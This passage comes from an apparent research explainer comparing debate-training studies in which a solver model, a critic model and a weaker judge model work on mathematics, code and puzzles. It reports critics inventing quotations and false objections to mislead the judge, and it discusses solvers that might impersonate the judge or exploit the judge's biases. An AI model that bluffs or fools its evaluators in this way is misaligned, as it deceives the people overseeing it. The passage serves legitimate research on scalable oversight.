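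The speeches before the weaker judge were worse than the verdicts. When the solver could not reply, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals were written in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and say that the method can work even if the critic lies. But the solver and critic share one set of weights, so the training that rewards good solutions also rewards bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves argue that rewarding bad behaviour in training can make a model more prone to it in general, and they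 offer debate as a way to prevent this. The accuracy figures show that the critic's habits did not ruin the solver's mathematics, but not whether the model became readier to mislead people elsewhere. Giving the critic separate weights might stop its habits from spreading, but would double the memory that training needs.

A truthful critic also had trouble persuading the judge. In a side experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

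### Why other experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

A solver can improve even while a critic is fooling the judge. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to invent faults, the judge accepts 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Most right solutions now lose, but they are still 30 percentage points more likely to win than wrong ones, so training still favours them. Elasky and colleagues also argue that approving a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A critic that fools the judge may therefore do less damage than a solver that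 fools the judge, as long as the solver still wins some debates.

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the problems used. The model in the study by Wells and colleagues could already solve and check most of its problems, so they restricted its private reasoning to make the task harder. When a task is easy, a critic has few real mistakes to expose. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that exposes only real mistakes can win at most 5% of debates. It could win another 19% by persuading the judge to reject a fifth of the right solutions. If the solver is right 70% of the time, honest criticism could win up to 30% of debates, and getting a fifth of the right solutions rejected would add 14%.

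Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also won almost every time on harder problems until the researchers limited how much it could write. The judge's strength also matters, since the critic invented quotations for the weakened judge even with a word limit.

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that required fewer resources. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. From these scores they could calculate how accurate the solver would be if it submitted the best-scoring of ten randomly drawn solutions, and how much that accuracy would change if the critic also chose its most damaging critique from ten. With this method, called best-of-N selection, the solver has a 65% chance of submitting a solution in the top tenth of scores,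 compared with 10% if it draws only once. Training similarly makes successful behaviour more common.

On programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped on both kinds of problem but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critics found an input that made the program fail, but hurt on a problem where even the best critics could not find one.

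According to a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, extra critiques help much more when used to average the judge's scores than when used to find the harshest attack. This would make the critic valuable mainly as a source of second opinions. The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two must train together.

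| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Code, puzzles and formal proofs |
| How the players improved | Training | Training | Selection from samples |
| Main restriction | Critiques of up to 150 words | Short private reasoning | No private reasoning |
| Effect of improving the critic | Needed to keep the judge reliable | Misled the judge | Almost none on average |

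Selection can miss behaviour that training would reinforce. If a solver impersonates the judge in one solution out of 1,000, 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example, but training can still make the behaviour routine. A fixed critic might therefore cope with the solutions a model already writes but fail once the model learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic may become useful only then. Its main experiments also covered just 28 problems, and its critics had to start writing before they had worked out what was wrong. They often raised several false objections before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

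These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Researchers could train the same model on easy and hard problems with the same judge and word limit, then vary the limit. They could also compare a fixed critic with one that learns throughout training.

### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics, a patient judge can often confirm that an objection is false by checking it line by line. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, a judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from talk that is only plausible. Suppose a solver recommends a higher minimum wage. The critic can truthfully say that some workers may lose their jobs, and a critic of the opposite recommendation can truthfully say that some will stay poor. Neither critic has to invent anything to win votes. If each has only 150 words, the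 judge may hear two good points without learning how much evidence supports either.

On tasks without known answers, researchers would also lose their way of checking whether training had worked. The DeepMind team could see the judge becoming less reliable only because the team knew the answers. For tasks where the answers are unknown, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful model as a substitute for the truth. This could catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But if both models share a bias, a solver that learned to exploit it would seem to be improving.

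Even in mathematics, the experiment measured only whether the final answer was right. The judge had to accept a correct answer that rested on bad reasoning, so it might still need to solve the problem itself after finding a flaw. On a disputed policy, people usually need the reasons as much as the recommendation, and the best answer may be a probability. Scoring only the final answer's correctness gives no credit for well-judged confidence, and neither does a school debate ballot. Forecasting questions would be a useful next test, because researchers could train a solver through debate, wait for the outcomes and score its stated confidence by squared error.
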